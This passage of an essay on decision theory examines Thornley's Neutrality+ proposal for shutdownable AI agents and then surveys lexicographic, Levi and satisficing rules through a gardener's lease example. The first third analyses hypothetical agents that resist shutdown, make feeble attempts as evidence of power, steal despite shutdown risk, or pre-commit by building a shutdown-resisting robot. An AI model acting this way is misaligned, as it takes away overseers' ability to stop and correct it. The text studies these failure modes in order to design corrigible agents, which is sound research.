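There is a good case for this beyond the ice cream example. If the agent preferred Y₂ to X₁, for example, it would also prefer X₂ to X₁, because X₂ is at least as good as Y₂. But it has no preference between X₁ and X₂, so it can't prefer Y₂ to X₁. So nothing Y might lead to is preferable to anything X might lead to, and at least one of Y's possible outcomes is worse than its counterpart in X.

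Let X₁ be what X yields if the problem ends after one period, X₂ what it yields if it ends after two, and so on. A POST-agent has no preference between these, because their horizons differ. It therefore prefers X to Y whenever X is at least as good at every possible horizon and better at one or more. This is Neutrality, the newer version of timestep dominance, and it is why the agent chooses Leave over Block. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland, Roman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents trained towards this goal were less likely than other agents to give something up to influence when they shut down, even in unfamiliar environments.

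### Putting the horizons on a common scale

Neutrality does not determine the choice when each option does better at some horizon. Thornley gives the example of an agent that earns money for a user. Exploit earns 1 in the first period and nothing afterwards, for totals of (1, 1). Invest earns nothing in the first period and 3 in the second, for totals of (0, 3). With either option, the agent has a 0.99 chance of reaching the second period.

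Invest is behind by 1 at horizon 1 and ahead by 2 at horizon 2, and the agent needs some way to weigh these differences. If its preferences at each horizon satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it has a utility function for horizon 1 and another for horizon 2. But each function has its own arbitrary unit, and nothing so far relates the units to each other. (The zero points are arbitrary too, but they do not matter, since changing one adds the same amount to both options.)

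To relate the units, Thornley uses what the paper calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider two lotteries in which the problem is equally likely to end after one period or two:

- Early has a total of 1 at horizon 1 and 0 at horizon 2.
- Delayed has a total of 0 at horizon 1 and 1 at horizon 2.

If the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries, a gain of 1 at horizon 1 counts for as much as a gain of 1 at horizon 2. The agent must be truly indifferent, meaning that any improvement to Early would make the agent prefer it. Thornley proves that, given the remaining conditions, the scale does not depend on which pair of lotteries the designer uses to set it.

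Designers may also choose unequal weights. If each unit counts for w₁ at horizon 1 and w₂ at horizon 2, Exploit scores w₁ + w₂ and Invest scores 3w₂, so Invest scores higher when w₂ is more than half of w₁. With equal weights, Invest beats Exploit by 3 to 2. If the weights are the actual probabilities of the two horizons, 0.01 and 0.99, the scores are the expected totals, 2.97 for Invest and 1 for Exploit.

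The choice of scale therefore determines how much each horizon counts, as probabilities do in the ordinary rule. Thornley explains that we can make an agent act as though one horizon were half as likely as another by training it to value an extra dollar at the first the same as an extra 50 cents at the second.

These weights are not beliefs, and they do not respond to evidence as beliefs should. Suppose the agent learns that it has only a 0.01 chance of reaching the second period, whatever it does. Invest's expected total falls to 0.03, against 1 for Exploit. An agent with equal weights still invests, because neither option's total at either horizon has changed. The agent can drop horizons it has already passed, but it does not reduce the weight on a later horizon when it learns that it will probably not reach it.

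Thornley suggests imagining how you would behave if you were certain you could not affect your chance of dying at each moment. You would still plant fewer slow-growing trees after a bad prognosis, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ as stated would plant as many as before. Thornley criticises earlier proposals by Armstrong and Holtman because their agents act as though they will never shut down, and so make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come first. Neutrality+ avoids this problem only if the designers guessed the likely horizons accurately enough beforehand.

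### From Neutrality to a complete ranking

The proof also needs transitivity and a weak form of independence. Here, independence means that if lotteries X and Y have the same horizon distribution, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between a mixture of X with a third lottery Z and a mixture of Y with Z in the same proportions.

With equal weights, the preference for Invest over Exploit follows in four steps.

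1. Let A be a lottery that is equally likely to end after one period or two, with totals of 0 and 2.5. Invest has totals of 0 and 3, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to A.
2. Add 1 to A's total at horizon 1 and take 1 from its total at horizon 2. This gives a new lottery, A*, with totals of 1 and 1.5 and the same even chances. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between A and A*.
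3. Exploit has totals of 1 and 1, so by Neutrality the agent prefers A* to Exploit.
4. By transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

Invest has a 0.99 chance of reaching horizon 2 and A has only an even chance, but under Neutrality this difference does not affect how the two compare. Probabilities are likewise irrelevant to the comparison between A* and Exploit.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with the option that has the greater sum, reduces it slightly while keeping its sum above the other option's, and makes every horizon equally likely. It then moves utility, a little at a time, from horizons where this option is ahead to horizons where it is behind, until this option dominates the other. When there are more than two horizons, each move changes two of them, and the weak independence condition guarantees that the rest make no difference.

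As Thornley states it, however, that condition is too strong, because it allows Z to be any lottery. Suppose Z is certain to end after two periods with a total of 0, and we form two 50–50 mixtures, one of Z and Early and the other of Z and Delayed. The agent is indifferent between Early and Delayed, so the condition requires it to be indifferent between the mixtures. But given horizon 2, the mixture with Delayed yields 1 a third of the time, since Z accounts for the other two thirds. Its expected totals given horizons 1 and 2 are 0 and ⅓, while those of the mixture with Early are 1 and 0. Neutrality+ therefore requires the agent to prefer the mixture with Early, which contradicts a condition that Thornley uses to derive Neutrality+.

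This looks easy to repair by applying the condition only where Z has the same horizon distribution as X and Y, or shares no horizon with them. Thornley's proofs use it only in those cases, and Neutrality+ satisfies the narrower version.

The agent began with no preference between any two outcomes with different horizons, but it can now rank any two options that give some chance to the same finite set of horizons. If the gardener followed the rule with equal weights, she would score Late at 10, Soon at 6 and Split at 5, so she would no longer have a gap between Soon and Late.

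### Recklessness about early endings

An agent that ignores its effect on the horizon will also ignore the risk of shortening it. In an example from Thornley, a money-making agent can work or steal. Working earns 1 in the first period and leaves the agent a 0.99 chance of reaching the second. Stealing earns 2, but people will probably catch the agent and shut it down, so its chance of reaching the second period is 0.01. If it reaches the second period, it earns another 100 whether it worked or stole.

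The totals are (2, 102) for stealing and (1, 101) for working. Stealing dominates, so no choice of weights can make the agent work, even though the expected total is 100 for working and 3 for stealing.

Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but considers it limited. The agent steals but then lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it. If they teach it to care about the law, so that stealing is worth 0 in the first period instead of 2, it will prefer to work. Thornley also points out that any agent whose goals do not match ours perfectly will sometimes do things we dislike.

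Retraining would stop the theft, but the agent would remain just as careless about ending early in other ways. The plan is to keep correcting the agent until no bad effects are left, which works best for mistakes that people can notice and undo. Threatening to shut down such an agent cannot deter it from anything. Designers would have to build whatever else they care about into its utilities at each horizon.

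A robot that follows this rule still avoids some kinds of harm. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car has not reached its horizon. Suppose the signal will come after four periods whatever the robot does. If it crosses a busy road now, it is equally likely to earn 1 in each of the four periods or to be wrecked and earn nothing. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns nothing in the first period and 1 in each of the other three. Its expected total is 3 if it waits and 2 if it crosses now, so it waits. Similarly, a gardener who followed the rule would pay to protect her bushes from frost but would not pay to keep her lease.

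### Survival as evidence

The rule uses an option's total given each horizon, so the agent has to consider what it would learn from lasting that long. This affects the earlier case in which surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be a sign of power. With equal weights, leaving the button alone scores 4, resisting with many resources scores 10, and resisting with few scores 11. The agent therefore resists with few resources, which raises its chance of a second period only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

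Thornley expects agents in such cases will usually make only feeble attempts, because surviving after a feeble attempt is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. But if no feeble attempt is available, the agent prefers the determined one to leaving the button alone, by 10 to 4. Thornley adds that surviving for a long time without resisting would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work. Both kinds of evidence matter less as the agent becomes surer of its power and of people's intentions.

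A related problem, called managing the news, arises when the agent can commit itself in advance. Suppose it will earn 1 in each of the first two periods, and a coin toss determines what happens after that. If the coin lands heads, the agent will certainly reach the third period but earn nothing there. If it lands tails, the agent has only a 0.2 chance of reaching the third period, where it would earn 3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails, which raises that chance to 0.8.

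| Option | Total at horizon 2 | Chance of tails given horizon 3 | Total at horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 1 in 6 | 2.5 |
| Robot | 2 | 4 in 9 | about 3.33 |

Building the robot dominates, so the agent should build it even under Neutrality. The robot raises the total at horizon 3 only by making tails a larger share of the cases that reach the third period. It does not change what the agent earns in that period after heads or after tails.

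If the agent could act only after the toss, it would leave the shutdown button alone, because giving up utility to resist would only lower the total at each horizon. The problem therefore depends on binding commitments, and Thornley argues that these will usually require giving up some utility. With equal weights, a robot is not worth building if it lowers first-period utility by more than about 0.42.

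The agent also has no reason to hide what it is doing. If building a secret robot would lower its utility by 1 and building an obvious one would lower it by 0.5, it will build the obvious one, even if this raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 0.01 to 0.99. Thornley suggests that when the agent can make a secret commitment with little loss of utility, it will probably commit to shutting itself down at once unless the news is extremely good. That would be fairly safe, but the agent would rarely do any work.

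Causal indifference, an older rule defined in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), deals with the coin case more directly. It also adds an agent's expected utilities with and without shutdown and leaves out the probability of each, but it calculates each expectation as though someone had set the outcome from outside, so that the agent learns nothing else from it. If someone imposes a third period, heads and tails remain equally likely. The expected total is then 3.5 with or without the robot, so even a small loss of utility from building the robot is a reason not to build it.

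### How mixing options can reverse a preference

The same feature makes Neutrality+ violate the ordinary independence axiom, as Thornley acknowledges with these three lotteries.

| Lottery | Probability of horizon 2 | Total at horizon 1 | Total at horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | none | 1 |

X dominates Y, so the agent prefers X. Now suppose it must choose between a fair coin toss for X or Z and a fair coin toss for Y or Z. The total at horizon 1 is 1 in both cases. At horizon 2, Z's low total lowers the average of both mixtures, but it lowers the average of the one with X more, because X reaches that horizon less often. The averages are about 1.83 with X and 2.78 with Y, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y.

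This is hard to defend to someone who found the flood argument convincing. If the coin selects Z, the choice between X and Y makes no difference, and otherwise the agent would rather have X. Thornley concedes that other people could exploit such preferences through a series of trades, and that an agent might change its preferences to avoid this. Thornley again replies that such a change would be difficult and use up resources, and that the agent would probably make it openly, so people could step in.

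Independence causes problems for incomplete preferences more generally. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. A gamble with an even chance of each trade gives her, on average, one extra apple and one extra orange, which she would prefer to what she has. But under Negative Dominance she cannot prefer the gamble to what she has, because she does not prefer either of its outcomes to what she has.

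Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and takes this as a reason to look for a theory without independence. Thornley, who relies on Negative Dominance to get from outcomes to lotteries, can welcome that conclusion. Someone more attached to independence could instead doubt that incomplete preferences are rational.

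### Who has reason to adopt the rule

Someone designing an agent that should not resist shutdown wants it to lack a preference between horizons. This lack of preference also lets the agent hold true beliefs about how its actions affect shutdown. Thornley counts this as an advantage over proposals to convince an agent that shutdown is impossible, because such an agent might discover that the belief is false or distort its other beliefs to fit it.

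Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the benefits of this approach outweigh its drawbacks. He compares such agents to a tax evader who reasons, like the person who ignored the air-raid siren, that he would rather have kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. In the experiments he discusses, agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to get more time. An ordinary agent presses it when the extra time would let it collect more coins, while a neutral agent is equally likely to press it or not. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because one can always add coins that can be reached only with the extra time.

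Thorstad criticises the training method, but Neutrality+ has the same drawback. If the second period were worth 1,000 to the agent instead of 2, the totals would be (1, 1001) for Leave and (0, 1000) for Block. The agent would still choose Leave, even though Leave's expected total would be 101 and Block's would be 900. Thornley could reply that this is the intended result, because the agent's goals may be bad. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, and Thorstad argues that the case for expecting such resistance relies on assumptions that still need support.

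The rule's starting assumption does not fit the gardener, because she has preferences between leases of different lengths. If she cannot affect the horizon, she can get the right answer by setting the weights equal to the probabilities, but that is ordinary expected utility. She would also have to reset the weights whenever she learned something new about her landlord.

A person might still have reason to follow the rule on someone else's behalf. A company that hires an interim manager wants her to plan sensibly for a stay of uncertain length, but not to spend its money on delaying her replacement. She may care a great deal about keeping the job and still accept that this should not influence how she does it. But the company would also want her to avoid conduct that would get her dismissed, and to start no long projects once it had chosen her successor. Following Neutrality+ alone would not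 lead her to do either.

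## Lexicographic rules that put one criterion first

To maximise expected utility or follow Neutrality+, the gardener needs to weight the second year relative to the first. A lexicographic rule needs no such weights, because she uses a second criterion only to break ties on the first, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match.

### Three rules for the gardener

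The rules differ in the criterion they put first.

- Earliest payment first: choose the option that pays soonest. If several pay equally soon, take the one that pays most then, and compare later payments only if those amounts are equal too.
- Largest payment first: choose the option with the largest single payment. If there is a tie, take the one that makes this payment earlier.
- Best worst case first: choose the option whose lowest total at any horizon is highest. If there is a tie, compare the next-lowest totals.

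| Option | First payment | Largest payment | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 3 in year 1 | 3 in year 1 | 3 |
| Late | 10 in year 2 | 10 in year 2 | 0 |
| Split | 1 in year 1 | 3 in year 2 | 1 |

If the gardener puts the earliest payment first, she chooses Soon, which pays in the same year as Split but pays more. She also chooses Soon if she puts the best worst case first. If she puts the largest payment first, she chooses Late.

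The two rules that favour Soon can disagree when an option has later costs. Suppose she could plant a crop that exhausts the soil (Strip). It yields 8 in the first year, but if she still has the plot in the second year, she must spend 9 to restore it. Strip's total is therefore 8 if she no longer has the plot in the second year and −1 if she does, so it ranks first by earliest payment but last by worst case.

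A more basic fault of putting the largest payment first is that it can favor a dominated option. Let Steady yield (6, 6), for totals of 6 and 12. Steady timestep-dominates Late, whose totals are 0 and 10, but the rule favors Late because it has the larger single payment. If the gardener removes dominated options before applying the rule, the choices between pairs can form a cycle. Let Quick yield (8, 0). Steady beats Late by dominance. Neither option dominates in the other two pairs, so Late beats Quick because 10 is more than 8, and Quick beats Steady because 8 is more than 6.

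She can avoid it by comparing totals at the last horizon instead of single payments, and using totals at earlier horizons to break ties. Steady then comes first with 12, Late second with 10, and Quick third with 8. A dominating option never has a smaller final total, so this version never conflicts with dominance. The other two rules never conflict with it either.

### The case for putting one criterion first

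Choosing the option that is better on the more important attribute is appealing partly because people don't have to decide how much of one attribute is worth how much of the other. *A Vague Theory of Choice over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) quotes the psychologist Amos Tversky and his colleagues, who say this takes less mental effort than working out a trade-off and provides a reason people can give themselves and others for their choice.

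The second advantage matters most when someone chooses on behalf of a group. If the members of a gardening club disagree about whether the landlord will renew, they will disagree about expected totals. But they can all still check that Soon guarantees 3 however long the lease lasts and that no other option guarantees as much. Ranking options first by their worst case requires a list of the possible horizons but not their probabilities.

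Lexicographic rules can also protect something that a person does not want to trade away. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use one because they want a robot to obey an instruction to shut down, however valuable its task is. If disobedience carried a large but finite penalty, a valuable enough task would outweigh it. They therefore give the instruction priority over the task, so the robot compares options by how well they do the task only if they follow the instruction equally well. They note that many ethical theories contain priorities of this kind.

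A lexicographic rule works best when the first criterion produces many ties. If the first criterion is whether an option complies with an instruction, many options may tie, and the second criterion can choose among them. If it is the size of the first-year harvest, two crops will hardly ever tie, so a gardener who compares exact totals will almost never consider the second year. Compliance can also stop producing ties once there is risk. If every action carries a slightly different chance of accidental disobedience, the smallest difference in risk decides the choice, and how well each action accomplishes the task never matters.

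### Large gains against trifles

Suppose the gardener can choose between Soon and an option that yields 2.99 in the first year and a million in the second. If she gives priority to the earliest payment or the best worst case, she gives up the chance of a million to gain 0.01. If she gives priority to the final total instead, she must choose 1,000.01 in the second year over 1,000 in the first, even if the lease will almost certainly end before she can collect it.

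Lexicographic choices violate the continuity axiom. Consider the payment streams (4, 0), (3, 10) and (3, 0). A gardener who compares first-year payments first, and later payments only to break ties, ranks them in that order. Continuity requires some lottery between (4, 0) and (3, 0) to be exactly as good as (3, 10). But if the lottery gives (4, 0) any chance, its expected first-year payment is above 3, and she ranks it above (3, 10). If it gives (4, 0) no chance, it is the same as (3, 0), and she ranks it below (3, 10). So no lottery between them is exactly as good as (3, 10), even if the 10 were a billion.

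One could argue that rationality does not require continuity. Benavoli and colleagues give it up deliberately because they want no amount of success at the task to justify disobeying. Someone might reasonably give a promise the same priority. That priority is harder to defend for 0.01 of a unit of fruit, especially as the first-year and second-year harvests are measured on the same scale.

The example also weakens the claim that these rules suit people who lack probabilities, because following either rule means acting on an extreme probability without stating it. An expected-utility maximiser would give up the 0.01 if q, the chance of the lease lasting into the second year, were more than one in a hundred million. The gardener may not know whether q is 0.2 or 0.6, but she can be confident that it is above that threshold. If she always puts the earliest payment first, she acts as though q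 were smaller than any positive number, and if she always puts the final total first, she acts as though the lease were practically certain to last.

Someone who needs the first harvest to get through the winter has a good reason to give the first year priority, but only until she has enough. Above that level, an extra 0.01 is as trivial for her as for anyone else. Her utilities can also reflect this need by falling steeply as the first harvest drops below what she requires. She could then protect the harvest while still accepting small losses for large later gains.

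### Ignoring small differences

The obvious fix is to ignore small differences on the first criterion. Manzini and Mariotti describe one such rule, Tversky's lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares two options on the more important criterion and picks the better one if the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise, the chooser decides by the next criterion.

Suppose someone takes the sooner of two payments if their dates differ by more than one month, and the larger payment otherwise. She can have 10 now, 11 in one month or 12 in two months.

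- She chooses 11 in one month over 10 now, because the dates differ by only a month and 11 is larger.
- She chooses 12 in two months over 11 in one month for the same reason.
- She chooses 10 now over 12 in two months, because the dates differ by more than a month.

Her choices form a cycle. Each one looks sensible alone, but a delay that is small enough to ignore twice is too large to ignore when she takes both steps together. A smaller threshold would not help, since someone could offer her payments that were closer together. (A later section considers whether others could exploit such a cycle.)

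She could instead sort the dates into fixed groups, such as "within a month" and "later", prefer the earlier group, and choose by amount within a group. This removes the cycle, because every date belongs to one group and the groups have an order. She would take 11 in one month from the three payments above. But she would also take 11 in one month over 1,000 in one month and a day, because the extra day puts the larger payment in the later group, which she rejects whatever the amount.

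She could instead apply the threshold to the whole menu. She finds the earliest payment on offer, discards everything more than a month later, and takes the largest of what remains. When all three payments are on offer, she discards the 12 and takes the 11. If the 10 is withdrawn, the 11 becomes the earliest payment, and she takes the 12 because it is within a month of the 11. Withdrawing a payment she was not going to take therefore changes her choice, which is the fault Chernoff objected to.

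### When discounted values are too close to rank

Manzini and Mariotti use a different kind of threshold. In their model, people first trade off time against money in the usual way, and use a lexicographic rule only when this gives no clear answer. The model is motivated by the idea that people see the future less clearly than the present, so someone who clearly prefers 1,000 euros now to 1,100 in a year may still hesitate between 1,000 in ten years and 1,100 in eleven.

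In the simplest version, a person values an amount x at date t at xδᵗ, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If one payment's value exceeds the other's by more than a fixed threshold σ, she chooses the more valuable one. If the values differ by σ or less, Manzini and Mariotti call the pair vague, and a secondary criterion decides. A person who gives prominence to outcomes then takes the larger amount, while one who gives prominence to time takes the earlier date. Each considers the other attribute only to break a tie.

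Vagueness differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice. If two discounted values differ by 0.5 and σ is 1, adding 0.1 to either still leaves the pair vague. The discounted values alone therefore leave the person with a preferential gap, and she uses the secondary criterion to choose.

The gardener could apply this rule to Soon and Late, with q as her discount factor and σ set at 1. Soon is worth 3 and Late is worth 10q, so she takes Soon if q is below 0.2 and Late if it is above 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, she takes Late if she gives prominence to outcomes and Soon if she gives it to time. This rule is much more moderate than the simple lexicographic rules, because in any choice between two payments she gives up at most σ in discounted value. She would never choose 0.01 over a million unless she discounted the million almost to nothing.

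Cycles are still possible. Manzini and Mariotti give the example of 10 at date 3, 9 at date 2 and 8 at date 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, these options have the following values.

| Payment | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| 10 at date 3 | 5.12 |
| 9 at date 2 | 5.76 |
| 8 at date 1 | 6.40 |

Suppose σ is 1 and the person gives prominence to outcomes. She chooses 10 over 9, and 9 over 8, because the discounted values in each pair are too close to rank and the first amount is larger. But she chooses 8 over 10, because their discounted values differ by 1.28, which is more than σ. People who give prominence to time can also choose in cycles if their discount factor is high enough that the larger, later payments have the greater discounted values.

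The cycle arises because the secondary criterion can disagree with the first. Here the larger amounts always have lower discounted values, so two steps towards a larger amount add up to a noticeable loss of discounted value. Someone who removes dominated options and then compares final totals avoids the cycle, because the second comparison never reverses the first.

The model also accounts for preference reversals. With a discount factor of 0.7 and σ at 1, a person chooses 9 now over 10 at date 1, because the 10 has a discounted value of only 7. If both payments move two dates further away, their discounted values are 4.41 and 3.43. The difference of 0.98 is just under σ, so someone who gives prominence to outcomes switches to the 10. Delay shrinks discounted values while σ stays the same, so a long enough delay makes any two payments too close to rank by discounted value. Someone who gives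 prominence to time would switch from the later payment to the sooner one, the opposite of what experimenters usually observe.

Doubling the amounts removes the reversal. 18 at date 2 is worth 8.82 and 20 at date 3 is worth 6.86. The difference exceeds the threshold, so the person takes the 18. Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge that this may seem odd, because someone willing to wait for an extra 1 should be at least as willing to wait for an extra 2. They suggest making the threshold a percentage of the amount at stake, so that scaling both amounts equally doesn't change the choice.

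Their model covers only single payments, so the gardener can use it to compare Soon with Late but not to assess Split, which pays in both years.

### What people do when they choose between sooner and later

Manzini and Mariotti intend their model to describe how people choose, and they regard the blurring as a limitation of human thinking. They cite several experiments whose results are difficult to explain by discounting. Tversky and colleagues found that 15% of their subjects chose in cycles that the framing of the questions could not explain. Roelofsma and Read found that most choices over time were intransitive. Rubinstein's experiments found kinds of decisions that both exponential and hyperbolic discounting have difficulty explaining.

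Preference cycles are especially hard for any kind of discounting to explain, because a discount function gives each dated payment a single value, and preferences that follow those values cannot form a cycle. This holds whether the function is exponential, hyperbolic or the result of uncertainty about the horizon. If someone's beliefs and tastes stay the same, no horizon distribution can explain why she prefers 10 to 9, 9 to 8 and 8 to 10.

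But a cycle does not prove that she follows a threshold rule. Someone who picked at random in each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time with three options, and at least one cycle 62.5% of the time with four. The direction of the cycles is therefore more informative than their number. Random picking produces cycles in both directions equally often. If people take the larger payment whenever the dates are close and the sooner one whenever they are far apart, nearly all their cycles should run the same way.

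Marzilli Ericson, White, Laibson and Cohen (2015), cited in *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022), concluded that simple heuristics explain choices between earlier and later money better than discounting does. This is evidence against discounting as a description of such choices, but it doesn't show that the heuristics are lexicographic, since people could also be roughly weighing time against money.

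When people choose between streams of income, they sometimes seem to violate dominance. Duffy and Smith (2013), in *Preference for increasing wages*, note earlier findings that people prefer a rising sequence of payments to a constant one, even when the constant one has the greater present value. In each of their four studies, this preference was stronger when the payments were larger. They found no evidence that the diminishing value of extra money contributed to this.

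Payments of 1, 2 and 3 have running totals of 1, 3 and 6, while three payments of 2 have running totals of 2, 4 and 6. If utility is just the amount paid, the constant stream timestep-dominates the rising one, and anyone who prefers the rising stream is making a mistake, since she could end up with less and could never end up with more. But if she enjoys seeing her income rise or finds it hard to save, her utilities would differ from the payments, so the constant stream might not dominate and her preference might not be a mistake.

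The same difficulty affects most attempts to draw advice from these experiments. Experimenters observe choices between sums of money, but the disputed rules concern utilities. Even if people did follow a lexicographic rule for utilities, that would not show that they should. Many people whose choices formed a cycle might want to revise one of them if someone pointed out the cycle.

Experiments can still help in more limited ways. An argument for a rule may assume that people find it easy to follow, which experiments can test. If people hesitate between two payments and still hesitate after one is improved slightly, that is some evidence that preferential gaps are real, though the gaps might disappear with a better estimate of the horizon.

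### Levi's rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a two-step rule for people who cannot assign a single probability to an outcome. As in Manzini and Mariotti's model, they first compare options by overall value, then use a simpler criterion to choose among those that remain. But Levi meant his rule as advice, and in it options remain unranked because the evidence is consistent with more than one probability.

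Such a person has a set of admissible probabilities, which for the gardener is the range of values of q that she is not prepared to rule out. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* describes and criticises Levi's rule, which works as follows.

1. Keep each option that has the greatest expected total under at least one admissible horizon distribution. These options are called E-admissible.
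2. From these, choose the option with the most security, which is the one whose lowest expected total across all the admissible distributions is highest.

(An option can tie for the greatest expected total under an extreme distribution even though another option dominates it. Bradley therefore removes dominated options as part of the first step.)

Suppose the gardener thinks that q is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Soon has the greatest expected total when q is below 0.3, and Late does when q is above 0.3, so both are E-admissible. Soon's expected total is always 3, whereas Late's could be as low as 2, so she chooses Soon. If her range runs from 0.4 to 0.8, only Late is E-admissible, and she chooses it without considering security.

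She will choose Soon whenever her range extends below 0.3, even if it runs from 0.29 to 0.95. Soon totals 3 at both horizons, so if it is best at some admissible q, Late must be worth less than 3 at that q and is therefore less secure. In general, if an option with a guaranteed total passes the first step, it is at least as secure as any other option that passes. This makes the rule cautious, but far less extreme than putting the best worst case first. If Late yielded 1,000 in its second year, a gardener who was sure that q was at least 0.01 would choose it.

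### Options that are best under no distribution

No other option on the list dominates Split, because it beats Soon at one horizon and Late at another. Split still fails the first step because E-admissibility requires it to beat or equal both of them at the same value of q, and no value of q allows that.

Split is flawed because a fair toss between Soon and Late has a greater expected total at both horizons. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, states the general result for incomplete preferences that a suitable set of utility functions represents. If all mixtures of the available options are also available, an option is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some function in the set. Without the mixtures, an option like Split can be undominated without maximising expected utility for any function in the set.

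An option of this kind can even have the best worst case. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example with a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. These are four of the example's six options.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
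| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Option 5 is the most secure, so someone who puts the worst case first chooses it. But it beats option 3 only when the probability of heads is below 0.35, and option 2 is then worth more than 2.6, so option 5 is never the best. Someone who follows Levi's rule removes it and chooses option 3.

Troffaes notes that a lottery with a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3 is better than option 5, with an expected value of 2.4 on both heads and tails. He takes this as a reason to doubt that option 5 is a good choice. Bradley doubts that the lottery is relevant. He asks why, if someone has to choose from a given list, it should count against an option that something outside the list would be better. He also considers it a fault in E-admissibility that an option can pass against each of its rivals separately but fail against all of them together. Split does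 this if every q from 0 to 1 is admissible. It is better than Soon for some values of q and better than Late for others.

The gardener could usually toss a coin, so Troffaes's point is hard to dismiss in her case. But the toss would still leave her with either Soon or Late. If she would rather be sure of at least something in either year, expected totals may not capture everything she cares about.

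### How security can change a choice

Bradley's main objection to Levi's rule uses an example with the same totals as Soon, Late and Strip. If every q from 0 to 1 is admissible and only Soon and Late are available, both options are E-admissible. The gardener then chooses Soon because it guarantees 3, while Late guarantees nothing.

Now she gains another option, Strip, with totals of 8 and −1. Soon beats Late only if q is below 0.3, and it beats Strip only if q is above 5/9. No value of q meets both conditions, so Soon is no longer E-admissible and she has to choose between Late and Strip. Late's lowest expected total is 0 and Strip's is −1, so she chooses Late. Adding Strip, which she doesn't choose, has switched her from the smaller-sooner option to the larger-later one and lowered her guaranteed total from 3 to 0.

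If she may choose by tossing a coin, the rule gives a more sensible result. A fair toss between Strip and Late has expected totals of 4 and 4.5, which dominate Soon's 3 and 3. She then has good reason to reject Soon, but she would choose a mixture of Strip and Late instead of Late alone. The most secure mixture gives Strip a probability of about 0.53 and has an expected total of about 4.2 at either horizon. The trouble in Bradley's example arises because the rule rejects Soon for doing worse than a mixture that the gardener isn't allowed to choose.

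Bradley also objects that the security step violates independence, and allowing mixtures does not remove this objection. To adapt his example to the garden, suppose a fair coin decides whether the gardener gets to plant anything. If she does not, she receives 6 if the lease ends after one year and nothing if it lasts for two. She must decide what she would plant before she knows the result of the toss.

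| Plan | Expected total at horizon 1 | Expected total at horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soon if she can plant | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Late if she can plant | 3 | 5 |

With every q admissible, both plans are E-admissible, and the threshold between them is still 0.3. But Late's plan now guarantees an expected total of 3, while Soon's guarantees only 1.5, so she plans to plant Late. If she had been certain to plant, she would have chosen Soon. Someone whose first criterion is the best worst case also switches from Soon to Late.

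The payment of 6 doesn't insure Late, even though it arrives in just the case where Late yields nothing. If she gets to plant, there is no payment, and Late leaves her as exposed as before. Bradley finds fault with every rule he considers that does more than remove dominated options. He concludes that people with imprecise probabilities may have no rule that positively endorses the options it leaves, and may have to settle for one that only rules some options out.

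## Satisficing: accepting an option that is good enough

Under each rule so far, the gardener chooses the option that ranks first on some criterion. If she satisfices, she accepts any option that meets a set standard. Suppose she has a bill of 1 to pay at the end of the first year and, if she still has the plot, a bill of 3 at the end of the second. She needs a total of at least 1 at horizon 1 and 4 at horizon 2. Soon falls short after two years and Late falls short after one, so she chooses Split, even though it never has the greatest expected total.

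People use the word "satisficing" for several different ideas, and an argument for one may not support the others. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word to describe how people search for an option when they have limited time and knowledge. The philosopher Michael Slote made the more controversial claim that one may settle for a good enough option while knowing that a better one is available. The gardener can also use satisficing as a tie-breaker, by applying her standard only to non-dominated options.

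### Standards at each horizon

The gardener's choice depends on where she sets the standard.

| Required at horizon 1 | Required at horizon 2 | Options that meet both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Split |
| 1 | 3 | Soon, Split |
| 0 | 4 | Late, Split |
| 1 | 5 | None |

Applying these standards requires no probabilities, just like ranking options by their worst case, but it is less extreme. Once an option meets the first-year requirement, she doesn't have to give up later harvests to raise its first-year total. With a standard of 1 and 4, she would reject Soon and take the option that yields 2.99 in the first year and a million in the second. With a standard of 1 and 3, both would be acceptable, so she could choose either, even though choosing Soon would mean giving up the million.

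If no option meets the standard, the usual advice is to lower it. But when she requires 1 and 5, she can lower either number. Lowering the 5 to 4 selects Split, and lowering the 1 to 0 selects Late. She then has to decide which requirement matters more, a trade-off that using a standard seemed to avoid.

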